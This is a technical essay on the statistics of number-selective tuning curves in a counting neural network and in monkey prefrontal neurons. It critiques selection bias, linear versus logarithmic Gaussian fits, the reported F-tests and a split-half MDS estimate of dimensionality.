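Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, trained two monkeys to judge whether two successive displays held the same number of dots. The first display contained 1 dot or any even number from 2 to 30. The monkeys saw it for half a second, then had to remember the number during a one-second delay. Nieder and Merten tested neurons for number selectivity with the same kind of analysis of variance that Nieder later applied to network units. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 150 (29%) were selective while the first display was visible and 138 (27%) were selective during the delay.

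Each number in the range was the preferred number of some neurons. The most common preference was again 1, and preferences for larger numbers were progressively less common, except for a slight excess at 26, 28 and 30 while the display was visible. Nieder and Merten conclude that all the selective neurons had peaked tuning curves.

This is much better evidence for preferences in the middle of the range than a test from 1 to 5 can give. A neuron whose response rises with the logarithm of number has covered only 61% of its range by 8, so noise would have to be large to make 8 its preferred number. The evidence is weaker near the top of the range, because the same neuron has covered 93% of its range by 24, and a little noise could make its preferred number 24 instead of 30.

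The neurons that preferred 1 or 30 remain ambiguous, because the experiment shows only one side of any peak they have. Nieder and Merten argue that these neurons are peaked too, since their curves were narrower than average relative to the preferred number, whereas monotonic neurons that supply the inputs for peaks across the range should include many with shallow slopes. They also point out that if peaks came from combining rising and falling neurons, both kinds should be clearly over-represented, but neurons preferring 30 were hardly more common than those preferring numbers in the middle of the range.

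These arguments count against only one way of building peaks. They don't show that a neuron preferring 1 has a peak there, since a response that drops steeply from 1 to 3 and then stays flat is still monotonic. For a counting network, the practical difference may be small, because a unit with this monotonic response would still in effect detect single items.

Researchers could easily run the same test on a counting network by retraining it with up to ten letters and checking how many units still prefer 5.

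### Peaks that come from sorting

Suppose a unit does not respond to number at all, and its five means are independent random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the largest is

$$E[\max]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}5\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx\approx 1.16$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The five values still average 0, so the other four have an expected value of −1.16/4, or −0.29. If a researcher sorts thousands of such units by their largest mean and averages each group, all five groups have a clear peak at "their" number.

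If responses were independent noise, grouping units by preferred number would produce a peak in the average tuning curve but no gradual decline on either side. A unit's value at 2 would be unrelated to its value at 3, so among the units that prefer 3, the average response to 2 would be no higher than the response to 1 or 5. The gradual decline in real tuning curves therefore rules out independent noise, but it doesn't rule out a sorting effect, because many kinds of irrelevant variation are smooth. A picture of three letters resembles a picture of four more than a picture of one in its area, its edges and the spread of its letters, so a unit that responds to some mixture of such features will tend to have similar average responses to neighbouring numbers.

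In a simple model of smooth variation, each unit's mean changes by a random amount from each number to the next. The change is equally likely to be up or down and has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the two cases, and its last row gives responses relative to the peak.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, share of units preferring each number | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
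| Independent noise, average curve of units preferring 3 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 1.16 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Random steps, share of units preferring each number | 27% | 16% | 14% | 16% | 27% |
| Random steps, average curve of units preferring 3 | −1.28 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.91 | −1.28 |

Random steps produce a graded peak and an excess of units that prefer 1 or 5, although nothing in the model favours any number. Units whose responses merely drift as the pictures change can therefore produce two of the signatures reported for the counting network.

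Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call using the same data for selection and final analysis "double dipping", and they count sorting as a form of selection. In one demonstration, they used all the data from a brain-imaging experiment to choose locations that responded differently to different conditions. They then trained a decoder on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object a volunteer was viewing and the task the volunteer was doing with more than 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they chose the locations from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). In the real data, the decoder could no longer identify the task, but it still identified the kind of object with about 75% accuracy.

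*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with single neurons. If researchers group neurons by their activity before a manipulation, the least active ones tend to become more active afterwards and the most active ones less active, even if the manipulation does nothing. This happens because each group was selected partly for noise that does not repeat in the second measurement.

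The remedy is to choose each unit's preferred number from one half of the trials and plot its curve from the other half. The two halves can then swap roles so that all the data are used. With this method, units whose responses are only independent noise have flat average curves. If noise puts a unit with a rising curve in the group for 4, its largest response in the second half will, on average, be at 5, whereas a unit with a real peak at 4 will still peak there.

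Sampling noise is a minor concern for the counting network. Each mean comes from 1,000 pictures, so its noise is smaller than the variation between pictures by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Sorting would create a peak of only 1.16/32, or 0.04 standard deviations of that variation. Recordings from neurons have far fewer trials, so sampling noise affects them much more. Smooth variation is the greater problem for the network, because a stable response to area or spread is the same in both halves of the pictures, and averaging over more pictures does not remove it. Choosing preferred numbers on one stimulus set and plotting the curves on another, in which area changes differently with number, would deal with both problems.

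Nieder and Merten checked the reliability of each neuron's preferred number by determining it separately from two random halves of the trials, and repeated this 100 times. The preferences from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.80 while the display was visible and 0.76 during the delay. The preferences are thus fairly reliable, but they are not necessarily peaks. A population of purely monotonic neurons, half rising and half falling, would prefer 1 or 30 in both sets of trials and could reach a correlation near 1.

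Nieder and Merten's comparison of correct and wrong trials may also contain a selection effect. When a monkey made an error, neurons responded to their preferred number at about 70% of the level on correct trials. Nieder and Merten take this as a sign that the monkeys rely on these neurons. But if the preferred numbers were chosen mainly from correct trials, noise would have inflated the responses to those numbers on those trials, and we should expect some decline on any other set of trials. Choosing the preferred numbers from a separate set of correct trials would show how much of the drop remains.

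### When the selection rule decides the shape

Researchers often study only the units most strongly related to number, and how they rank the units can determine which tuning-curve shapes they find. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, using 17 language models from five developers. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded units in its intermediate layers.

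They first ranked units by the linear correlation between activation and number. In all 17 models, every top unit was monotonic. This ranking made that result inevitable, because the rising and falling sides of a peak in the middle of the range cancel out in a linear correlation. The third unit in the invented example above, with responses of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, has a correlation of 0 with number, but a quadratic curve explains 92% of its variation.

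For the second ranking, Wu and colleagues used such quadratic fits. They fitted the curve on either the even or the odd numbers and scored it on the rest, so a chance spike at a single number could not raise a unit's score. Among the 30 best units of each model, they counted a unit as peaked if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more variation than a straight line and had its peak between 5 and 36.

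They also checked whether peaked units responded to the number or only to particular digits. They replaced numerals with words, such as "17" with "seventeen", and correlated each unit's tuning curves for the two formats. The last column of the table gives the average correlation over all well-tuned peaked units in a model, including those outside the top 30.

| Family | Models | Peaked, linear ranking | Peaked, quadratic ranking | Digit–word correlation |
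|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 0% | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 0% | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0% | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0% | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0% | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlations between formats were higher for the peaked units than for randomly chosen units. But the correlations for randomly chosen units reached 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement between formats was not specific to the peaked units. Wu and colleagues conclude that the peaked units are partly independent of the format, and less so in most Qwen models.

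These language models are not recurrent networks, and they received written numbers instead of pictures, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many peaked units a counting network contains. In any network, however, a ranking should not favour one of the shapes being compared.

A quadratic ranking is also biased, because it can misclassify monotonic units as peaked. For example, a unit's activation might rise steadily up to 10 and then stay the same up to 40. A straight line explains 46% of this unit's variation, while a quadratic curve that peaks at about 26 explains 83%. If the unit reached the top 30, it would count as peaked although its response never falls. Some of the peaked units in the audit could be misclassified in this way, but not all. One unit in a Llama model, for example, has a visible peak near 18, and its curves for digits and words nearly coincide.

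A fairer test would be to fit each unit with the best monotonic curve and the best peaked curve, each of any shape, and compare them on trials used in neither fit. This would also work for the counting network, although with five numbers the evidence for a peak at 2 or 4 would depend on a single point on one side.

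## What does it show if a Gaussian fits better on a logarithmic number scale?

A Gaussian is the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution. Thompson and colleagues found that it fits the network's five average tuning curves better on a logarithmic number scale than on a linear one. The two models are

$$g_{\text{lin}}(n)=A\exp\left(-\frac{(n-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad g_{\log}(n)=A\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln n-\ln m)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

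The *centre* $m$ is the number at which the curve peaks, and the *amplitude* $A$ is its height there. The *width*, $\sigma$ or $s$, is the distance from the centre at which the curve has fallen to 61% of $A$. This distance is a number of items on the linear scale but corresponds to a ratio on the logarithmic scale, where a width of 0.5 means that the response falls to 61% of $A$ when the number is $m$ multiplied or divided by 1.65.

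Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the squared *residuals*, the gaps between the measured responses $y(n)$ and the curve, add up to as little as possible. The usual measure of goodness of fit compares this sum, RSS, with the variation in the data:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{RSS}}{\sum_n (y(n)-\bar y)^2},\qquad \text{RSS}=\sum_n (y(n)-g(n))^2$$

An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit, and a flat line at the mean response $\bar y$ has an $R^2$ of 0.

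Suppose a unit's tuning curve is exactly a logarithmic Gaussian with a preferred number of 2 and a width of 0.5. The table shows the unit's responses and the closest linear Gaussian fit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.19 | |
| Best linear Gaussian centred on 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Best linear Gaussian with any centre | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

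A linear Gaussian centred on 2 must give the same response to 1 and 3, because both are one item away, but the unit responds almost twice as strongly to 3 as to 1. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 4 are equally far from 2, and the unit responds equally to them. If the linear Gaussian's centre is free to move, it shifts to 2.38 and the fit becomes quite good, even though the linear model is wrong.

### The linear and logarithmic hypotheses

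The comparison of scales comes from an older question about why people and animals find it harder to tell 8 from 9 than 2 from 3. The difference they need grows roughly in proportion to the numbers, which is called Weber's law. Two hypotheses explain this. On the linear hypothesis, successive numbers are equally far apart on an internal scale, but the tuning curves widen in proportion to their centres, so a curve centred on $m$ has width $\sigma = wm$ for some constant $w$. On the logarithmic hypothesis, the curves all have the same width $s$, but successive numbers lie closer and closer together.

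The predictions for behaviour are almost the same. To see this, divide the distance between the centres of two curves by their typical width, which measures how well they separate two numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$d_{\text{lin}}=\frac{b-a}{w\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}},\qquad d_{\log}=\frac{\ln (b/a)}{s}$$

With $w$ and $s$ both at 0.5, the linear hypothesis gives 0.78 for 2 against 3 and 0.44 for 4 against 5, while the logarithmic hypothesis gives 0.81 and 0.45. No realistic experiment on errors could detect differences this small.

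Measuring how the width changes with number doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses either. For a linear Gaussian centred on $m$ with $\sigma = wm$, the points one standard deviation from the centre are $m(1-w)$ and $m(1+w)$. On a logarithmic axis, these points are $\ln\frac{1+w}{1-w}$ apart, which does not depend on $m$. Both hypotheses therefore predict curves that widen with number on a linear axis and keep the same width on a logarithmic one.

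If the logarithmic hypothesis is right, tuning curves on a linear axis fall more gently toward larger numbers, as in the example above. If the linear hypothesis is right, they are symmetric on a linear axis and fall more gently toward smaller numbers on a logarithmic one. A Gaussian is symmetric, so how well it fits on each axis measures how symmetric the curves are on that axis.

### Neurons in the prefrontal cortex

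*Coding of Cognitive Magnitude* (Nieder and Miller, 2003) introduced this test for neurons. Two monkeys saw a display of one to five dots for 0.8 seconds, waited one second, and judged whether another display had the same number of dots. Of 352 neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 131 were tuned to number while the first display was visible and 111 during the delay. Nieder and Miller rescaled each tuned neuron's responses to run from 0% to 100%, averaged the neurons with the same preferred number, and fitted a Gaussian to each average curve.

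They used four scales: the number itself, its square root, approximately its cube root (an exponent of 0.33), and its logarithm. The roots represent Stevens' law, in which the strength of a sensation is a power of the stimulus, and the logarithm represents Fechner's law. They also fitted the monkeys' behaviour, measured as the share of trials on which the monkeys judged the second display to match the first. The table gives the mean $R^2$.

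| Scale | Neurons, display visible | Neurons, delay | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Power 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Power 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Each of the three compressed scales fitted significantly better than the linear one (p < 0.05 for the neurons). Nieder and Miller point out that the differences are small, as expected, because a Gaussian tuning curve is only slightly skewed when plotted on the wrong scale and a Gaussian still fits it well. For example, the fit to the noiseless invented unit above still has an $R^2$ of 0.90 on the wrong scale.

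The evidence against the linear scale is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in particular. The square root, a much milder compression, already gives about two-thirds of the improvement for neurons. Going from a power of 0.33 to the logarithm adds 0.03 in each period.

Nieder and Miller also report that the curves' widths hardly changed with preferred number on the logarithmic scale but grew with it on the linear scale. On the logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to the widths had a slope of −0.001 while the display was visible and −0.012 during the delay. They take this as evidence for nonlinear coding. The result rules out a linear scale with constant width, but a linear scale with widths proportional to number would give the same result.

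Another of their measures does bear on the skew. For each average curve with its peak at $n$, they found the numbers below and above the peak, $n_s$ and $n_l$, at which the response had fallen to 75% of its maximum, and calculated

$$\frac{n_s}{n}\cdot\frac{n_l}{n}$$

This index is 1 for a curve that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale and below 1 for a curve that is symmetric on a linear scale. For preferred numbers 2 to 4, it averaged 1.10 (SD 0.14) while the display was visible and 1.02 (SD 0.09) during the delay. Linear Gaussians of the same overall width would give about 0.93 and 0.96. The averages are closer to the logarithmic prediction, but the two predictions differ so little that three curves provide little basis for choosing between them.

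Nieder and Miller also compared the neurons' tuning curves with behavioural curves from the monkeys' choices. On the logarithmic scale, the neurons' curves were about 1.5 times as wide as the behavioural ones, and this ratio was nearly constant across numbers. We would expect a constant ratio if the monkeys' errors came from the imprecision of these neurons, though the ratio doesn't prove that they did. The trained counting network makes too few errors for such a comparison, but it would be possible partway through training, when the network still confuses neighbouring numbers.

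### The network's two F-tests

For the counting network, Thompson and colleagues first posted the result as F(1, 10) = 21.6, with p < 0.001. In the published article it is F(15, 15) = 3.16, with p < 0.05. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which determine how large an F-value chance alone would produce. In the usual F-test for comparing two models, they follow from the number of data points $N$ and the numbers of parameters $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the smaller and the larger model:

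$$F=\frac{(\text{RSS}_1-\text{RSS}_2)/(p_2-p_1)}{\text{RSS}_2/(N-p_2)}$$

Thompson and colleagues don't state the parameter counts behind their tests, so what follows is an inference from the reported figures. Five curves with five points each give 25 data points. If every curve has its own amplitude, centre and width, each model has 15 parameters, which leaves 25 − 15 = 10 degrees of freedom, matching the 10 in F(1, 10). The 1 would mean that the logarithmic model has one more parameter than the linear one. But the two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference should be 0, and calculating the F statistic would require dividing by zero.

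The published degrees of freedom are consistent with a different test, the ratio of two mean squared residuals. To leave 15 degrees of freedom for each model, each would need 10 parameters, or two per curve, as it would if, for example, the centre of each curve were fixed at the preferred number.

Both versions seem to report the same fits. If the logarithmic model's RSS is 1, an F(1, 10) of 21.6 implies a linear RSS of 1 + 21.6/10, or 3.16, which is the published ratio. The same fits cannot leave both 10 and 15 degrees of freedom, so at most one of these counts is right. Checking the Summerfield Lab's public analysis code would show which.

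The choice matters, because the same residuals give very different p-values:

| Test | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-parameter test, as first posted | F(1, 10) = 21.6 | 0.0009 |
| Ratio of residuals, as published | F(15, 15) = 3.16 | 0.016 |
| Ratio of residuals, three parameters per curve | F(10, 10) = 3.16 | 0.042 |

The p-values for the two ratios are one-sided. A two-sided test of whether either scale fits better would double them, and the last one would no longer be below 0.05.

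None of the three tests suits the problem. The extra-parameter test requires *nested* models, where fixing some parameters of the larger model turns it into the smaller one. For example, a Gaussian centred on 2 is nested in a Gaussian with a free centre. The larger model can never fit worse, so the test checks whether it fits better by more than an extra parameter would improve the fit by chance. The linear and logarithmic Gaussians are not nested, because no choice of centre and width turns a bell curve in $n$ into a bell curve in $\ln n$. Either may fit better, and neither has an extra parameter to test.

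The ratio test doesn't need nested models, but it assumes that the two sets of residuals are independent. Here both sets come from the same 25 points. A point that is too high by chance will usually lie above both curves, so the two sums of squares rise and fall together, and their ratio stays closer to 1 than it would if they were independent. This dependence alone would make a ratio of 3.16 stronger evidence than its p-value suggests.

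Other dependencies work in the opposite direction. The 25 points all come from one network and one set of pictures, and the same 1,000 pictures of three letters supply the response to 3 for all five curves. The points therefore contain less information than 25 independent measurements would. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models that are not nested, shows how much this matters. For two models with the same number of parameters, the scores differ by $N\ln(\text{RSS}_1/\text{RSS}_2)$, here $25\ln 3.16$, or about 29, which would make the logarithmic model 1.8 million times better supported. That figure is no more trustworthy than a p-value of 0.04, because it also treats the 25 points as independent.

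A more basic problem with any p-value here is that the residuals must be mostly systematic. Sampling noise in the 25 points is negligible, so a new set of pictures would give almost the same curves and almost the same ratio. The curves are therefore not exactly Gaussian on either scale. If they were exactly Gaussian on the logarithmic scale, that model's RSS would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous. The ratio of 3.16 is better read descriptively, as meaning that the logarithmic Gaussian leaves about a third as much squared error as the linear one. It doesn't measure how good either fit is, since $R^2$ values of 0.99 and 0.97 give about the same ratio as 0.90 and 0.68.

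### How little five numbers can tell

With numbers from 1 to 5, most of the five tuning curves give almost no evidence about whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. The next table extends the invented example to every preferred number. Each curve is an exact Gaussian on a logarithmic scale with a width of 0.5, and each entry is the $R^2$ of the best-fitting Gaussian on a linear scale.

| Preferred number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
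|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian with any centre | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Linear Gaussian centred on the preferred number | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Detecting skew requires data on both sides of a peak, and the curves for 1 and 5 have data on only one side. When its centre is free to move, the linear model fits the curve for 1 almost perfectly by placing the centre at −0.45, even though a picture can't contain a negative number of letters. The curve for 4 has only one point above its peak, so nearly all the evidence comes from the curves for 2 and 3. These curves are also less typical of the counting network, where more units prefer 1 or 5 than the numbers in between.

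Whether the centre is free makes a large difference for these two curves, so a report of a better logarithmic fit should state which parameters were free and give the $R^2$ for each curve.

A narrow range also makes it hard to tell one compressed scale from another. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) gives a parallel from vision, where the patch of the visual field that a neuron responds to has a constant size near the centre of gaze and grows in proportion to distance from it only further out. Logarithmic spacing would predict proportional growth all the way in. Someone who measured only near the centre would conclude that the scale was linear. A number scale such as $\ln(n+c)$ would behave similarly, nearly linear for numbers well below $c$ and nearly logarithmic for numbers well above it.

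Even over wide ranges of numbers, experiments have not distinguished the logarithm from other compressed scales. When Nieder and Merten tested prefrontal neurons with 1 to 30 dots, all the compressed scales fitted the average curves better than the linear scale, but they did not differ significantly from one another. In *Compressed Scaling of Abstract Numerosity Representations in Adult Humans and Monkeys*, Merten and Nieder gave 36 people and two monkeys the same matching task over this range. They fixed each Gaussian's centre at the correct number. They left out the curves for 1 and 2, which were incomplete, and those above 20, which the choice of test displays might have distorted. The table gives the mean $R^2$ for behaviour.

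| Scale | Monkey M | Monkey W | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Power 1/2 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Power 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The logarithmic scale was significantly better than both power scales for one monkey, but the power scales did at least as well for the human volunteers. Merten and Nieder suggest that mathematical education may gradually make people's scale more linear.

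The shape of the curve is uncertain, as well as the scale. To map one curve in detail, Merten and Nieder had the monkeys compare 15 dots with every number from 1 to 29. The Gaussian's $R^2$ rose from 0.80 on the linear scale to 0.96 on the logarithmic scale for one monkey, and from 0.91 to 0.97 for the other. A different symmetric peak, built from two S-shaped curves, gave the same $R^2$ values. These data support a curve that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but they don't show that it is Gaussian.

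The same question of scale applies to monotonic neurons. Of the 31 that Roitman and colleagues found, 28 varied significantly with both the number of dots and its logarithm. The average correlation was slightly higher with the number itself for rising neurons (0.86 against 0.82), but stronger with the logarithm for falling ones (−0.82 against −0.73). A significant relationship with the logarithm is therefore not evidence against a linear one, and different neurons in the same area may follow different scales.

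### Skewed averages without a logarithmic code

The average of several units' tuning curves can be skewed even when none of the individual curves is. In this invented example, two units prefer 2, and each has a tuning curve that is exactly Gaussian on a linear number scale.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow unit, centre 2, width 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wide unit, centre 2.45, width 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
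| Average | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The average curve is skewed toward larger numbers, and a Gaussian on a logarithmic scale fits it with about a tenth of the squared error of the best Gaussian on a linear scale. This advantage is larger than the counting network's, even though the individual units are symmetric on the linear scale. The skew comes from sorting units by preferred number, which groups together all centres between roughly 1.5 and 2.5. In this group, the unit with the higher centre also has the wider curve. The linear hypothesis predicts that width increases with centre, though in this example it increases more than proportionally.

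A skewed curve can also come from a feature of the pictures that changes less with each added letter, such as horizontal spread, the distance between the leftmost and rightmost letters. For one to five letters, the spread averages 0, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0 columns, so the steps shrink even faster than those of a logarithm. Suppose a unit's tuning to spread has a symmetric peak at two columns, with a width of one column. If we ignore the variation among pictures with the same number of letters, its responses to one to five letters are 0.14, 1, 0.61, 0.28 and 0.14. A logarithmic Gaussian fits this curve far better than a linear one, even though the unit responds to spread and does so symmetrically.

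Averaging over glimpses can produce long tails, which may add to the skew. Sorting alone is a less likely cause, because in the random-step model of irrelevant variation, the average curve for units preferring 3 is symmetric on a linear scale. So the network's skew probably arises because adding a letter to a picture with few letters changes its activity more than adding one to a picture with many. This can happen whether or not the network has an internal scale for number.

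### Fairer comparisons

Linear, power and logarithmic scales all belong to one family, which makes it unnecessary to pick a winner from a short list. Replace $n$ in the Gaussian with

$$u_\lambda(n)=\frac{n^\lambda-1}{\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=1$ this is the linear scale shifted by one, for $\lambda=0.5$ it is equivalent to the square root, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes $\ln n$. A researcher can fit $\lambda$ along with the other parameters and report an interval for it. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 would exclude the linear scale and the square root, while one from −0.5 to 0.8 would exclude only the linear scale. The linear and logarithmic models are both special cases of this larger one, so a test for an extra parameter would at least be the right kind of test. But five points per curve and four parameters would leave only one degree of freedom, which is another reason to retrain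 the network on more letters. Ten letters would double the number of points and put both sides of the peaks from 2 to 9 within the range.

Fitting each unit separately would avoid the problems of group averages. Brain-imaging studies already fit each point of the cortical surface separately. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* does this with logarithmic Gaussians in children and adults. The best of them explained 73% of the variation in children and 72% in adults, on data not used for fitting. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* likewise estimates a centre and a width for each point in each person. Each point still pools the activity of many neurons, whereas a network's units can be measured individually.

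With so little sampling noise, holding out half of the pictures would seldom change which scale fits better. Holding out a number is a stricter test. For example, the researcher fits both models without the responses to 4 and checks which model predicts those responses better. Control sets of pictures would show whether the preferred scale applies to number or to a feature such as spread or total area.

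The results should then be reported as a distribution over units. *Capturing the diversity of biological tuning curves using generative adversarial networks* (2017) makes a related point about fitting circuit models to motor cortex recordings. A method that compares model and data too simply will match the average tuning curve but miss the differences between neurons. In the counting network, a logarithmic scale might fit 60% of units better and a linear scale the other 40%, or the logarithmic scale might fit nearly all of them slightly better. A single F-value for five averages cannot distinguish these cases.

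Finally, the conclusion is about a type of network, so the fits should be replicated across whole training runs. Thompson and colleagues trained the network 20 times but report only one F-value for the tuning curves. Repeating the fits in every run would show how often each scale fits better. If neither scale had an advantage, each would fit better in about half of the runs, and a split of 15 to 5 or more extreme in either direction would have a probability of 4%. This test needs no assumption about residuals, because the runs are independent. *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* comes closer to this design. It records responses over 30 repeated runs of a network and fits Gaussians on the same kinds of scale that Nieder and Miller used. Untrained networks would also be a useful comparison, and *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers* applies the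 same fits to one.

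## How does a split-half analysis estimate the number of dimensions?

Tuning curves describe units one at a time, whereas the last of the four signatures that Thompson and colleagues report concerns all 1,024 recurrent units together. The units' joint activity could vary in 1,024 directions, but Thompson and colleagues estimate that three are enough to describe it.

### Principal components and multidimensional scaling

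*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each of $n$ pictures and a column for each unit, with the mean of each column subtracted. The covariance matrix of the units is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$$

Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the points along $v_i$, and the components run from the largest variance to the smallest. A picture's score on a component is its coordinate along that direction. The first $k$ components explain this share of the variance:

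$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots}$$

In the first invented example, unit A responds to one, two and three items with 1, 2 and 3, and unit B responds with 0, 1 and 0. After subtracting each unit's mean, the three points are (−1, −0.33), (0, 0.67) and (1, −0.33). The two units are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the units' axes. The squared values add up to 2 along A and 0.67 along B, so the first component explains 75% of the variance.

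*Classical multidimensional scaling* (MDS) starts from the distances between points and works out coordinates that reproduce them. It takes the matrix $D^{(2)}$ of squared distances, here 2, 2 and 4, and subtracts the row and column means:

$$B=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,J D^{(2)} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

If the distances are Euclidean, $B$ equals $XX^{\top}$. The MDS coordinates are the eigenvectors of $B$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the three points, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.67, the same as the sums of squares in the PCA.

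The two methods agree because any table can be written as $X=USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is diagonal. The principal components are the columns of $V$, and the scores on them are $XV=US$, which are also the MDS coordinates. Only the sign of each axis and the rotation of axes with equal variance are arbitrary. With a different measure of distance, such as one minus a correlation, the two methods can give different maps.

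MDS places the pictures relative to one another, but unlike PCA, it doesn't provide $V$, which gives the position of each axis in the space of the units. Units C and D from the same invented example therefore produce exactly the same MDS map as A and B.

### Why a better fit is no evidence for another dimension

Each component adds a non-negative variance to the total explained. The share explained therefore never falls as components are added, even if the activity is pure noise, and it reaches 100% once all are included. Many researchers count the components needed to reach a fixed share, commonly 80% according to *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021). With eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, raising that share from 80% to 95% raises the estimate from two dimensions to three.

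A held-out test seems to avoid the arbitrary threshold, but holding out pictures is not sufficient. Suppose a researcher finds the components on half of the pictures and uses them to describe a new picture $x$ by its scores. The squared error of this description is

$$\lVert x\rVert^2-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x\cdot v_i)^2$$

Each extra component subtracts its squared score from the squared error on a new picture, so the error can't rise, even if the component fits only noise. This happens because the scores are computed from the new picture's own activity. The curve can peak only if the scores come from other data.

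The held-out data can come from a second measurement of the responses to the same stimuli. Suppose the true responses have variance $s$ along some direction, and each measurement adds independent noise with variance $v$. If a researcher predicts the second measurement from the first but leaves this direction out, the average squared error along it is $s+v$. Including the direction changes the error to $2v$, the noise of both measurements, so it improves the prediction only if $s$ is larger than $v$. As the researcher adds directions in order of variance, the held-out fit should rise while the added directions contain mostly signal and fall once they contain mostly noise.

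### The procedure for the counting network

In the methods section of Thompson and colleagues, the analysis has these steps:

1. Split the 5,000 test pictures at random into two halves.
2. Within each half, calculate the distance between the responses to every pair of pictures, and use classical MDS to reduce each picture's activity to $k$ coordinates. The two halves go through this step separately.
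3. Fit a multiple linear regression that predicts the full activity of the first half from its $k$ coordinates.
4. Apply this regression to the $k$ coordinates of the second half, and measure how much of the variance in the second half's activity it explains.
5. Repeat the process for 1,000 random splits, and take the $k$ with the highest variance explained.

The highest value came at $k=3$. In the supplementary figure caption of their preprint, Thompson and colleagues interpret this $k$ as the number of dimensions that capture the part of the activity consistent across splits.

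Their results section instead describes reconstructing one half from reduced versions of the other. The two halves contain different pictures, so a picture in one half has no counterpart in the other. Reconstruction across halves would need a way to match them, such as averaging the responses to all pictures of each number. The preprint's caption does mention a "mean response", which could be this kind of average or just the average over glimpses. If it is an average for each number, the five mean responses can fill at most four dimensions, and a result of three would be out of a possible four rather than 1,024. However, the methods section specifies distances between the responses to single pictures, which counts against this interpretation.

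### What the peak at three measures

If the analysis followed the methods section, it isn't obvious why there should be a peak. The second half's coordinates come from its own activity, and extra dimensions normally can't hurt in that case. They can hurt here only because MDS was run on each half separately, so the third coordinate in one half may not correspond to the third coordinate in the other.

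The effect can be worked out exactly. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of the first half and $w_i$ that of the second. The regression in step 3 learns that one unit of coordinate $i$ stands for one step along $v_i$. In the second half, however, one unit of coordinate $i$ is a step along $w_i$. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between these two directions and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $w_i$, then, apart from a tiny difference between the halves' means,

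$$R^2_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i\,(2\cos\theta_i-1)}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Adding a dimension improves the fit if $\cos\theta_i$ is above one half, which means the matching axes of the two halves are less than 60 degrees apart. Otherwise it makes the fit worse.

In this invented example, the activity has exactly two dimensions, with 60% of the variance along the first and 40% along the second. A negative $R^2$ means the prediction is worse than using the mean.

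| Second half's axes compared with the first half's | $R^2$, one dimension | $R^2$, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both turned by 30° | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Second axis flipped | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Order swapped | −0.60 | −1.00 |

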